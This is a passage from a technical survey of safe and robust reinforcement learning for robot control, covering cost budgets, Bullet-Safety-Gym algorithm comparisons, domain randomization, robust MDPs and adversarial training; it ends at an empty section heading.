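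One controller often has several kinds of constraint at once. Input limits are typically hard, because a motor cannot exceed its maximum thrust, while state limits may be soft. Soft limits are also useful in MPC. If a gust pushes the quadrotor above a hard ceiling, no plan starting from there satisfies the constraint, so the planner finds no solution. With a soft limit, it can still plan a way back down.

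The probability in a chance constraint can apply to each step or to the whole episode. If a quadrotor has a 99 percent chance of staying below the ceiling at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 500 steps without a violation is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Violations on a real quadrotor come in runs, so the true figure would be higher, but it can't be calculated from the per-step probability alone. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list the whole-episode version separately, as a joint chance constraint, and note that it is hard to solve directly.

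They also prove a useful link to budgets:

probability of any violation in an episode ≤ expected number of violating steps

With 0/1 costs, the right-hand side is the expected cost H, so a budget of 0.05 guarantees at most a 5 percent chance of any violation. A budget of 25 doesn't limit that chance, because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is also conservative. Policy A has a violation in one episode out of ten, but its expected cost is 20, so it would fail the budget of 0.1 needed to guarantee at most a 10 percent chance.

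*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines costs using this principle and shows that discounting weakens the guarantee. Many RL algorithms discount later costs by a factor such as 0.99 per step. At that rate, a violation 500 steps into the episode adds less than 1% as much to the total cost as an immediate one, so the budget must be smaller to compensate.

A budget can also apply to each episode instead of the average. Wachi and colleagues show that this is the same as a limit at every step equal to whatever remains of the budget. Policy A's bad episode would use up a budget of 25 after half a second above the ceiling, and any further violation would break the rule. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements this by using the remaining budget and time to set a threshold for each action.

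### When the reference path itself breaks the limit

In many tracking tasks the reference path stays well inside the limits, so a controller that tracks well also satisfies the constraints, even if it ignores them. Yuan and colleagues avoided this with what they call an "impossible" tracking task for the planar quadrotor, in which the constraints are narrower than the path, so no controller can follow the whole path without violating them.

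If a flying robot's reference height follows a smooth wave between 0.5 and 1.5 metres but the height limit is 1.3 metres, the best controller that obeys the limit follows the wave up to 1.3 metres, flies level until the wave comes back down, and then rejoins it. Its root-mean-square error (RMSE), the usual measure of how far a robot strays from its reference path, is about 8 centimetres in height. Any controller with a lower error must have crossed the limit, yet ranking by RMSE alone would place it above the best controller that obeys the limit.

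The constraint conventions also lead to different behavior on this task. Under the every-step rule, the controller cannot follow the top of each wave, because it lies over the limit. Under a cost budget, a policy can earn more reward by following the wave over the limit for as many steps as the budget permits.

### Limits that a robot can break only once

An average budget suits harm that adds up. Heat in a motor, wear on a gear and time spent in a restricted area all grow roughly with the number of violating steps, and a small difference in the total rarely matters. An average budget is also practical for training because, as Wachi and colleagues point out, expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so algorithms built for one extend easily to the other. And where disturbances have no firm upper bound, there may be no policy that is certain to satisfy a hard constraint,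 but researchers can still compare policies by their expected cost.

Adding up violating steps does not work when the first violation destroys the robot. If touching the ceiling wrecks the quadrotor, the 200 violating steps in policy A's bad episode represent one crash and four seconds of flight that could not have happened. Ending the episode at the crash makes the simulation more realistic, but each episode can then record at most one violation, so a policy that crashes every time stays far below the budget of 25.

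A budget can still represent a fatal limit if the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a crash ends the episode, and costs are not discounted. The expected cost is then exactly the probability of a crash, and the budget d is the crash rate the designer accepts, perhaps 0.001. This is a joint chance constraint written as a budget, and it is a legitimate use of the constrained Markov decision process, though d is far below the usual 25. Once the policy is fairly good, the algorithm has very few crashes to learn from.

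The every-step rule is a more natural fit for limits where a single violation is fatal, because a controller can't accept a crash in exchange for a better score. A controller with an accurate model can also plan around the rule directly. But the rule makes policies more cautious, and Wachi and colleagues note that policies that must satisfy their constraints with probability 1 usually earn less reward.

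Simulation tests the every-step rule on only a sample of episodes. After ten episodes without a crash, the crash probability per episode could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The 128 episodes that Tomilin and colleagues use would lower that bound to 2.3 percent if none had a crash. Showing a rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 consecutive episodes without a crash.

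The yes-or-no limits in the Real-World RL suite are best used for measurement. They can monitor any policy, including one trained without regard to safety. Violations of each limit are counted separately, so an engineer can treat a hard landing differently from a joint that moves slightly too fast, but the engineer must decide which violations are fatal.

Designers can also set the simulated limit inside the real one, say at 1.4 metres under a 1.5-metre ceiling, so that the robot survives most violations. How far the robot exceeds the limit then matters more than the number of violations. With a 0/1 cost at each step, a quadrotor that hovers five centimetres over the limit for four seconds (200 steps) gets a total cost of 200 but is unharmed, while one that jumps eleven centimetres over it for a single step hits the ceiling with a total cost of 1.

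## Bullet-Safety-Gym and its tests of constrained reinforcement learning

Bullet-Safety-Gym applies a cost budget to 16 simulated tasks, and Gronauer compared five RL algorithms on them. Many of the tasks come from earlier papers, whose results were hard to compare because each paper used its own selection of tasks. Gronauer rebuilt them in PyBullet because most existing suites depended on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that was not yet free.

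### Four bodies and four tasks

Each of four simulated bodies attempts each of four tasks. The bodies differ in how hard they are to control:

- Ball is a sphere on flat ground, and the policy pushes it with a force in two directions.
- Car has four wheels and follows the design of MIT's RaceCar. The policy sets a wheel speed and a steering angle.
- Drone follows the design of the AscTec Hummingbird, a quadrotor. The policy sets the speed of each of the four rotors, so it has to keep the drone upright as well as steer it.
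- Ant has a torso and four legs, and the policy sets eight joint torques.

The policy observes the full state of the robot's body, which is 7 numbers for Ball and Car, 17 for Drone and 33 for Ant. When there are obstacles to detect, it also receives 24 simulated laser readings.

| Task | Reward | Cost | Budget per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | moving fast clockwise, close to a large circle | leaving the zone between two boundary lines | 25 |
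| Gather | collecting green apples | touching red bombs | 0.2 |
| Reach | approaching and entering a series of goals | hitting solid obstacles or crossing marked areas | 10 (25 for Ant) |
| Run | running along an avenue | crossing its edges or exceeding a speed limit | 25 |

In Circle, the target circle is wider than the permitted zone, so the reward encourages the robot to leave the zone, much as in safe-control-gym's "impossible" tracking task. In Run, a policy soon breaks the speed limit as it gets better at running, and the algorithm has to reduce a large constraint cost early in training.

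### Why only the finished policy counts

Gronauer ignores every violation during training. After the last update, he switches off the random exploration noise and measures the policy's reward and cost. He reasons that the policy should be safe before anyone puts it on a real machine.

The policy then also has to stay within its budget when the physics changes, and most of the trained policies left little margin. In 28 of the 52 results where a constrained algorithm met its budget, the policy used at least 90 percent of it, because training does not reward leaving budget unused. A policy that uses 98 percent of its budget in simulation would exceed it on a real robot with only slightly more violations.

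### How the algorithms handle the budget

The policy is a small neural network with parameters θ. All five algorithms run the current policy for a batch of 32,000 steps (64,000 for Drone and Ant), estimate which inputs led to more reward or cost than expected, and adjust θ.

Trust-region policy optimization (TRPO) ignores the cost. Gronauer includes it to estimate how much reward is available without any safety requirement. From the batch, it estimates the slope g of the expected reward, then looks for the parameter change Δθ that solves

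maximize gᵀΔθ subject to ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ δ

The matrix F measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the policy's choices, so δ limits how differently the new policy may act. This limit, called the trust region, is needed because g is accurate only near the current policy.

TRPO-L adds a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works as a price on violations. The algorithm maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and adjusts the price after each batch:

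λ ← max(0, λ + α(H − d))

H is the average cost per episode in the batch, d is the budget and α is a learning rate. At λ = 2, a violating step is worth taking only if it brings at least two extra units of reward.

Suppose the multiplier's step size α is 0.01, the cost limit is 25 and the policy starts with a cost of 125. The multiplier rises by 1 after the first batch and keeps rising while the cost exceeds the limit. Once the cost has fallen to 20, the multiplier falls by only 0.05 per batch. The policy therefore stays too cautious for a long time, and then the multiplier can drop too far and the cost exceeds the limit again. Gronauer observed costs oscillating around the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting, and that readers should not mistake the method for a hard safety filter.

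Engineers have tried to damp the oscillation with a PID controller, which also reacts to the current error and how fast it is changing, but this adds more settings to tune. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), changing one of these settings moved the average cost on the CarPush task from about 35 to 121.

Primal-dual optimization (PDO) also carries a multiplier from batch to batch and uses it to weigh the reward gradient against the cost gradient. Gronauer's version differs from TRPO-L in that it does not shrink steps that turn out badly, and it updates the multiplier with Adam, an optimizer that scales each step by the size of recent gradients.

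Constrained policy optimization (CPO) does not carry a price forward. It puts the budget into the trust-region problem and solves for the multiplier afresh at every update:

maximize gᵀΔθ subject to H + bᵀΔθ ≤ d and ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ δ

Here b is the slope of the expected cost. If the cost is 30 and the budget is 25, the step must lower the predicted cost by at least 5. If no step inside the trust region can do that, CPO ignores reward for that step and only reduces cost. CPO then checks the step against its estimates and shrinks it if necessary, up to 25 times in Gronauer's setup.

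*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* calls CPO the first general-purpose safe RL algorithm to guarantee safety at each update. The guarantee assumes that the starting policy already meets the cost limit, and it covers only the expected cost. *CSPO* (2026) explains that, in practice, CPO relies on linear approximations of reward and cost because the exact problem is intractable.

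Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) first takes a step to improve reward alone, as TRPO would, and then projects the resulting policy onto the set of policies that it estimates satisfy the constraint.

### What the comparison found

Gronauer tested each constrained algorithm with nine settings per task, combining three trust-region sizes with three values of a second parameter. The second parameter was the multiplier's learning rate for TRPO-L and PDO, and a smoothing factor in the cost estimates for CPO and PCPO. He ran every setting with four random seeds and averaged the results. The table shows the setting with the highest reward among those that met the budget or, if none did, the one with the smallest violation. Training took between 3.2 million steps (BallRun) and 96 million (AntReach).

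The table gives costs as multiples of the budget, so a cost above 1 is over budget. It gives only the cost for TRPO. For the constrained algorithms, it gives the reward as a percentage of TRPO's, followed by the cost in brackets.

| Task | TRPO (cost only) | TRPO-L | CPO | PDO | PCPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BallCircle | 3.19 | 96% (0.97) | 72% (0.99) | 87% (1.03) | 89% (0.93) |
| CarCircle | 5.49 | 76% (0.89) | 34% (0.97) | 63% (0.91) | 71% (0.93) |
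| DroneCircle | 5.10 | 75% (0.93) | 43% (0.99) | 80% (0.56) | 5% (0.93) |
| AntCircle | 11.8 | 74% (0.97) | 33% (0.98) | 73% (0.92) | 42% (1.00) |
| BallGather | 2.47 | 75% (1.09) | 71% (0.82) | 75% (0.91) | 85% (0.98) |
| CarGather | 4.78 | 53% (1.35) | 40% (0.82) | 59% (0.98) | 51% (0.96) |
| DroneGather | 3.20 | 63% (0.71) | 51% (0.92) | 38% (0.81) | 29% (0.85) |
| AntGather | 4.54 | 11% (0.82) | 14% (0.57) | 8% (0.37) | 8% (0.60) |
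| BallReach | 3.43 | 55% (0.81) | 32% (0.99) | 52% (0.83) | 11% (0.96) |
| CarReach | 5.66 | 2% (0.78) | 4% (0.88) | 4% (0.84) | 0% (1.14) |
| DroneReach | 2.63 | 21% (0.90) | 8% (1.21) | 10% (0.90) | 1% (0.84) |
| AntReach | 4.16 | 32% (0.94) | 32% (0.46) | 32% (0.97) | 29% (0.58) |
| BallRun | 9.28 | 25% (0.52) | 18% (1.05) | 18% (3.58) | 9% (0.30) |
| CarRun | 19.4 | 23% (0.87) | 21% (1.02) | 17% (3.94) | 23% (0.91) |
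| DroneRun | 18.4 | 18% (1.60) | 35% (0.96) | 18% (5.72) | 29% (1.01) |
| AntRun | 38.9 | 63% (0.61) | 52% (0.98) | 60% (0.48) | 60% (0.98) |

Gronauer counts TRPO-L as the best of the constrained algorithms in 10 of the 16 tasks, though two of those (AntReach and CarRun) are ties at the table's precision. Its best result is in BallCircle, where it kept 96 percent of TRPO's reward and cut the cost from about 80 to 24.

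TRPO's cost in AntRun was 38.9 times the budget, or about 970 per episode of 1,000 steps. If each violating step adds 1 to the cost, the unconstrained Ant broke a limit on almost every step. For the other three bodies in Run, TRPO's cost was also more than 90 percent of the number of steps. A constrained policy that earns a quarter of TRPO's reward in Run may be doing quite well, because most of TRPO's reward probably comes from speeding. Nobody knows the best reward possible within the budget, so the table can rank the algorithms but can't show how far they fall short of it.

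The results on CarReach are harder to excuse. The constrained algorithms earned 0 to 4 percent of TRPO's reward, and PCPO, which earned none, still exceeded the cost limit. A controller that hardly moves the car toward its goals is not useful, even when its cost is acceptable.

TRPO-L exceeded the cost limit in two Gather tasks, while PDO far exceeded it in three Run tasks. The way each algorithm updates its multiplier probably explains some of this difference. TRPO-L changes its multiplier in proportion to the excess cost, which is below 1 in Gather and can exceed 200 in BallRun, yet Gronauer tried the same three learning rates on every task. PDO uses Adam, which evens out such differences in scale. This would help PDO in Gather and slow it down in Run. But PDO met the limit in AntRun, so the updates can't fully explain the results.

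No single setting satisfied the budget across all tasks, so settings had to be searched for separately in each task. Even with the best of nine settings, every constrained algorithm exceeded the budget in at least two tasks. These results are averages over seeds that differed from one another, and Gronauer reports that all the algorithms struggled to stay within the budget consistently from one run to the next. All of them violated the constraints during training, and he concludes that this family of algorithms may be unsuitable for learning on real robots where constraints must hold at all times.

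Some apparent weaknesses came from the training procedure. In earlier tests, CPO overshot its budget when the exploration noise stayed constant. When Gronauer gradually reduced the noise to zero, CPO could meet the budget.

### What the suite leaves out

All five algorithms in the comparison learn without a model of the plant, so it can't show whether MPC or another controller that uses the equations of motion would have met the budgets more easily. The suite also lacks the simulated disturbances that Yuan and colleagues built into safe-control-gym.

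Each episode in Bullet-Safety-Gym reshuffles the starting positions, but the robot's body and the number and type of obstacles stay the same. Gronauer hopes that this will make policies less vulnerable to changed conditions. It may help with unfamiliar arrangements of obstacles, but it doesn't expose a policy to a heavier drone or a weaker motor. Gronauer judges only the finished policy, on the grounds that it should be safe when it reaches a real robot, but he reports no hardware trials to test this.

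### Later use and newer results

Gronauer has since marked the project as an archive, provides the code as is, and refers users to Safety Gymnasium and safe-control-gym. The last recorded change to his repository was in July 2023. The tasks remain in use mainly through Zuxin Liu's packaged copy of the code, which works with the newer Gymnasium interface. *DSRL*, a collection of recorded robot data for offline RL, installs this copy by default. In offline RL, an algorithm learns from recordings without controlling the robot during training.

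The strongest recent results on the Run and Circle tasks come from offline reinforcement learning. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, a method that estimates from the data whether a state still allows the robot to avoid all future violations. If it does, training pushes the policy toward more reward, and otherwise toward less severe violations. FOCAL met the cost budget on all eight tasks, with an average cost of zero (to two decimals) on six of them. Of the seven methods it was compared with, only FISOR also met the budget on every task, and FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on seven of the tasks.

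None of the constrained algorithms Gronauer tested in 2022 met the budget on all eight of these tasks, but those results are not directly comparable with Keswani and colleagues' results for FOCAL. According to *GAS* (2026), episodes in the offline datasets last 100 to 500 steps, while Gronauer's last 250 to 1,000. Keswani and colleagues use a budget of 5 instead of 25, which permits a smaller share of violating steps on every task except AntRun, where the share is the same. They also scale rewards to the best and worst episodes in the data rather than to TRPO. Each of their scores comes from 60 test episodes, so a task with no observed violations could still have a true violation rate of nearly 5 percent of episodes. They state that FOCAL does not guarantee safety at every state, because its estimates sometimes classify unsafe actions as safe.

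*LOCU* (2026) and *CORMA* (2026) use harder versions of the Circle tasks with several constraints at once, on speed as well as position. Gronauer had suggested this extension for future work.

Progress is less clear for algorithms that learn by trial and error. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) reward the policy for staying within its cost limit and gradually turn this reward into a penalty as the cost passes the limit. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks they tried, their method kept to the limit better than CPO, PCPO and two Lagrangian methods, but earned slightly less reward. The exception was CarReach, even though they had raised its limit from 10 to 25.

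Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, also used CarReach with a budget of 25. The car must get past eight puddles and a box that moves in a circle. They trained six policies with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to a simpler relative of TRPO. Over 1,200 test episodes, 20.8 percent went over budget and 13.2 percent exceeded four times the budget. Adding feedback from a model that compares images with text descriptions made no detectable difference. They found that the suite has no working way to fix an episode's random layout, so they could not test two policies on the same layouts and relied on a large number of episodes instead.

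## How benchmarks simulate disturbances and errors in the model

The policies in Gronauer's tests never met a heavier drone or a weaker motor. safe-control-gym can simulate both, along with noise, pushes and awkward starting positions. With these additions, the control loop becomes

xₖ₊₁ = f_ξ(xₖ, uₖ + dₖ, wₖ)

yₖ = xₖ + vₖ

where ξ stands for the plant's physical parameters, d alters the input on its way to the motors, w is an outside force and v is an error in the measurement. The initial state x₀ can vary too. Yuan and colleagues provide options at each of these five places:

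| Where it enters | Options in safe-control-gym | Example on a real quadrotor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial state | random draw | someone releases it at a tilt |
| Physical parameters | random mass and moment of inertia (for the cart-pole, both masses and the pole length) | a camera that nobody weighed |
| Input | white noise, step or impulse | a worn propeller |
| Measurement | white noise, step or impulse | a height sensor that reads 3 cm low |
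| External force | a fixed or random force, or one chosen by a second program | a draught, or a person pushing it |

White noise adds a new random error at every control step, a step disturbance is an offset that switches on and stays on, and an impulse is a brief kick. A disturbance's effect depends on its shape as well as its size. For example, if a 27-gram quadrotor has 50 control steps per second and no feedback, a step disturbance of 0.029 newtons in its thrust, about the weight of three grams, changes its speed by 1.09 metres per second after one second. White noise with that standard deviation typically changes the speed by about 0.15 metres per second, because most of the errors cancel, and an impulse of the same size lasting one control step changes it by 0.02. A controller that copes with white noise may therefore still fail under a constant error of the same size.

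The list has no delays or stuck sensors, which the Real-World RL suite adds.

### A 27-gram quadrotor with a 30-gram model

If the vertical quadrotor weighs 27 grams but its controller's prior model uses 30, the controller's hover thrust is 0.294 newtons instead of 0.265. The excess thrust accelerates the quadrotor upward at (30/27 − 1) × 9.8 ≈ 1.09 metres per second squared.

A proportional-derivative (PD) controller, one of the simplest feedback rules, corrects the thrust in proportion to the height error and the speed:

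T = m̂ [g + k_p (z_ref − z) − k_d ż]

Here m̂ is the assumed mass, z_ref is the reference height, and k_p and k_d are gains that the engineer chooses. The quadrotor comes to rest where the thrust equals its true weight mg. Setting ż to zero and T to mg gives

z − z_ref = (1 − m/m̂) g/k_p = 0.98/k_p

With k_p = 10 and k_d = 6.3 (in metres and seconds), the quadrotor settles 9.8 centimetres above its reference height after about two seconds, so it would hit a ceiling 5 centimetres above that height.

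The offset persists because the PD rule lowers the thrust below 0.294 newtons only while the quadrotor is too high or climbing. Doubling k_p halves the offset to 4.9 centimetres, but a larger gain amplifies measurement noise. The standard remedy is an integral term, which adds up the height error over time and keeps lowering the thrust until the error is zero. A learning-based controller can also remove the offset by estimating the mass from flight data. A benchmark that gives every controller a wrong mass therefore partly tests whether the controller's designer included such a correction.

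### Wrong parameters and missing physics

The 30-gram model uses the right equation with a wrong parameter value. Other errors come from physics the equation leaves out, and changing the parameter values cannot correct them.

The planar quadrotor's equations, for example, omit drag, so a level quadrotor has no sideways acceleration, whatever its mass, while a real one slows down. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2025) simulates a 0.75-kilogram quadrotor with a drag of 0.62 newtons for each metre per second of airspeed. At five metres per second, drag slows it by 4.1 metres per second squared. Training a policy on planar quadrotors with random masses and moments of inertia would not expose it to this deceleration.

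Motor lag is also outside the equation. Zhang and colleagues model it as

ω̇ = (ω_des − ω)/τ

where ω is the rotor speed, ω_des is the commanded speed and τ is 0.01 seconds. The thrust now depends on earlier commands as well as the current one. In a plant without lag, changing the mass changes how strongly the plant responds to a command, but the response is still immediate.

Battery sag, the drop in voltage during a flight, is closer to a parameter error. A quadrotor flying vertically whose motors give 90 percent of the commanded thrust accelerates exactly like one that is 11 percent heavier. Randomizing the simulated mass therefore covers battery sag at any one moment, but the mass usually stays fixed for the whole episode, while a real battery drains. Similarly, a lighter mass can imitate ground effect, the extra lift close to the floor, at one height but not at others.

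Randomizing parameters may still help the policy cope with physics the simulator leaves out, if it gives the policy more margin. Random external forces can stand in for drag more directly. But some of those forces will push the quadrotor forward, which drag in still air never does, so the policy also has to handle disturbances that won't occur.

### Training for the average plant

In domain randomization, the researcher chooses a range for each uncertain parameter and draws new values for every training episode. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, write the objective as

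maximize over θ: E_ξ [ J(π_θ, ξ) ]

where J is the expected reward of policy π_θ on a plant with parameters ξ, and E_ξ is the average over the random draws.

The average can hide a poor result on a rare plant. Suppose that 90 percent of the training quadrotors weigh 27 grams, the other 10 percent carry a camera and weigh 35 grams, and training can adjust only the assumed mass in the PD rule above. An assumed mass of about 28 grams minimises the average squared error. The light quadrotors then hover 3.5 centimetres too high, and those with cameras hover 24.5 centimetres too low.

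The range of variation used in training can decide whether domain randomization helps at all. Vinitsky and colleagues used the RL algorithm PPO to train two sets of policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They randomized mass and friction for one set and kept them fixed for the other, then tested both sets across the randomized range. The randomized policies earned an average reward of 3,864, while the policies trained without variation earned 5,659. The randomized policies did well at low friction but much worse elsewhere. When the researchers changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times the normal value, domain randomization became the best method they tested.

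### Planning for the worst plant

A robust Markov decision process replaces the average with a minimum. The designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible plants, and the policy has to do as well as possible on the worst of them:

maximize over π: min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P)

For the two kinds of quadrotor, the best assumed mass is now 31 grams. Both kinds are then off by 12.6 centimetres, which is half the earlier error for quadrotors with cameras but more than three times the earlier error for the others. The proportion of each kind no longer matters, so a designer who wrongly includes a very unlikely plant in the set increases the error on every flight.

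The worst case is also hard to compute. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), show that even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient on every such problem. Researchers usually assume rectangularity, which lets an imaginary opponent choose the worst behaviour separately in each state. Standard algorithms then work, but Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, warn that the resulting policies can be highly conservative. For example, the opponent could make the same quadrotor weigh 25 grams just below the ceiling and 29 just above the floor. The policy has to allow for both, even though a real quadrotor's mass doesn't change like that in mid-flight.

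Without rectangularity, a policy can gain a lot from remembering what has happened. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two actions and two possible worlds, and each action leads to the good state in only one of the worlds. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random every time, but one with memory can choose at random once, use the result to identify which world it is in, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, memory raises the guaranteed return from 24.9 to 49.3. Similarly, a quadrotor's controller could infer from an unexpectedly fast climb that the quadrotor is lighter than expected.

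### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses a learned policy to approximate the worst case. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) is based on the idea that modelling errors act like extra forces. For example, the quadrotor's three-gram mass error has the same effect at hover as a steady upward push of 0.029 newtons. RARL therefore trains a second policy, the adversary, to push on the robot, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between the two policies, keeping one fixed while the other improves.

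On the cart-pole, the adversary pushes the middle of the pole. When the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary learns to push the pole further over. When the cart is moving quickly under an upright pole, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart must speed up even more to stay under the pole. Pinto and colleagues limit the adversary's force because too strong an adversary would prevent the robot from learning anything. On several simulated robots, the resulting policies coped better with changed mass and friction than policies trained without an adversary, although neither mass nor friction had been changed during training.

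*Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes how the adversary can learn faster than the robot's policy, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training.

Vinitsky and colleagues found another weakness, overfitting to a single adversary. For example, if an adversary blows wind from the north while a robot learns to walk east, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over once the wind stops. Their method, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), trains several adversaries at once and picks one at random for each episode, so the robot can't rely on the wind coming from one side. When they tested policies against adversaries from other training runs, those trained against a single adversary did very badly, while those trained against three still performed well.

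They also tested the policies on robots with unusual combinations of friction on different body parts. None of the methods had trained on these exact combinations. The average rewards were:

| Robot | No disturbances in training | Domain randomization | One adversary | RAP, three adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 |
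| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 |

RAP beat the single adversary on all three robots, but domain randomization beat RAP on two of them. These adversaries could only add to the robot's inputs, by up to a quarter of the robot's input limit, and Vinitsky and colleagues note that this cannot represent large changes in mass or friction. Friction acts at the feet, while these adversaries could act only through the motors. An input disturbance could in principle reproduce a mass error on a quadrotor, but it would have to grow with the thrust, and an adversary limited to 5 percent of hover thrust could not reproduce an 11 percent error. Pinto and colleagues let their adversary push directly on chosen parts of the body, which may explain why a single adversary helped more in their tests.

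### safe-control-gym's robustness test

Yuan and colleagues compared several of these approaches on the cart-pole. They changed the pole's length in one test and added white noise to the force on the cart in another. Two of the controllers, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) and GP-MPC, used a prior model. LQR calculates a feedback rule from a linear approximation of the plant. GP-MPC is a form of MPC that corrects its model with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The other controllers were ordinary PPO, PPO trained with random pole lengths, and RAP.

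Changing the pole length affected LQR and GP-MPC less than the model-free policies. Training with random pole lengths made PPO more robust. RAP resisted the input noise, as expected from its training, but was less robust to the wrong pole length, as the limits of its adversary would suggest. A shorter pole falls faster. By the equations of motion, the tilt of a half-metre pole doubles in about 0.13 seconds, compared with 0.18 for a one-metre pole.

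The prior model gave no clear advantage against input noise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the noise may have hurt GP-MPC's performance because the controller ran at a lower frequency to save computing time, which let the effects of the noise build up between corrections.

They think even an inexact model helps a controller generalize across similar plants. That is plausible, but the test favours such controllers because pole length is already a parameter in their equations. Friction in the hinge, which the equations omit, would have been a harder test. The comparison also covers only one plant, with one disturbance at a time, so it doesn't show that model-based controllers are more robust in general.

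### Stress tests with a more detailed quadrotor

Zhang and colleagues built their suite on RotorPy, an open-source quadrotor simulator, partly because they considered safe-control-gym's planar quadrotor too simple for realistic tests. Theirs moves in three dimensions and includes drag and motor lag. It can meet:

- gusts that vary in speed and direction;
- an off-centre payload that attaches or drops off in mid-flight;
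- a constant force or torque;
- motors that each give more or less thrust than commanded;
- a delay before each command takes effect.

The suite can also give a controller an inaccurate model of the quadrotor. Drawing every parameter independently can produce an impossible aircraft, such as one that is lighter than the original but harder to turn. Zhang and colleagues therefore include a mode that scales the whole quadrotor together. If the model's arms are 20 percent too long, its mass is too large by a factor of 1.2³ ≈ 1.7 and its moment of inertia by 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5. The suite then adds random errors of up to 20 percent to each parameter.

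They compared seven controllers, five of which adapt during flight. Without disturbances or model errors, all seven completed every flight, with an average position RMSE between 3.0 and 7.4 centimetres. The suite can also steadily strengthen a disturbance until a controller's success rate drops to a chosen level, such as 10 percent. In one test of this kind, they ran 100 trials while raising the wind speed from 0 to 5 metres per second. Ordinary MPC, an adaptive version of it and a non-adaptive geometric controller (which works directly with the drone's orientation in three dimensions) succeeded in every trial, although their errors grew with the wind.

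However, a flight fails only if the quadrotor strays more than five metres from its reference path. A controller could therefore score 100 percent even if it would hit a ceiling half a metre above that path on every flight.

The controllers differed more in the payload test. As the payload grew from nothing to twice the quadrotor's mass, the geometric controller performed much worse, while two of the adaptive controllers kept high success rates. The simulated quadrotor can lift this load because its motors produce thrust of up to about four times its weight, but a Crazyflie could not lift twice its own mass because its maximum thrust is 2.25 times its weight. The geometric controller completed a circle with a command delay of 0.06 seconds but became unstable at 0.07 seconds.

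### Newer benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning

RL researchers have built larger suites. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides six simulated control tasks with defined uncertainty sets, to standardize tests of worst-case performance. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks and can disturb the observation, the reward, the input or the plant. It distinguishes disturbances present in both training and testing from those present only in testing. On HalfCheetah, random noise lowered PPO's reward in both cases, but more so when training had not included it. In another test, a large language model used as the adversary generated false state readings for a simulated Ant, which harmed performance more than random errors from the same range.

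*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, testing robust and standard RL algorithms under 273 disturbances. It scores performance on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference results for each task. Robust methods led standard ones by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points under the harshest. For the walking robots, the mildest disturbances changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10 percent, and the harshest changed them by 40 percent.

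Methods did not reliably do best against the disturbance they were designed for. One method trained against false observations was also the strongest against disturbed inputs, and domain randomization of physical parameters did best with delays as well as with changed physics. RAP's result on the cart-pole fits its training, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such a match can't be assumed. When they combined several disturbances, their strongest methods scored less than half of what they had scored without disturbances.

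Most of these suites mainly measure reward, so a high robustness score is little evidence that a policy satisfies constraints. Chen and colleagues measured both reward and constraint satisfaction on a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer, under conditions outside the training range. They compared PPO with domain randomization to SPiDR, a safe RL method that adds a penalty where randomized models predict different next states. Both opened the drawer in about 99.6 percent of episodes, but SPiDR stayed within the cost budget for the arm's joint limits in 84 percent of episodes and PPO in none. The PPO policy had no cost budget in training, so randomizing the physics taught it to open the drawer under many conditions but not to respect the joint limits.

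## Delays, faulty sensors and slow computation in the Real-World RL suite

The Real-World RL suite simulates the delays and stuck sensors that safe-control-gym lacks. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine challenges that keep RL out of real systems:

1. learning from little data;
2. delays;
3. large numbers of states and inputs;
4. constraints;
5. conditions that the policy can't observe or that change over time, such as wear or a failing sensor;
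6. rewards with several goals or unclear ones;
7. computing each input fast enough;
8. learning only from recorded data;
9. explaining the policy to the people who operate the system.

The suite adds all but the last of them to tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies. The main experiments use the cart-pole (1 control input), a two-legged walker (6), a four-legged robot called the quadruped (12) and a humanoid (21). Scores run from 0 to 1,000 per episode.

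### How a buffer makes a controller late

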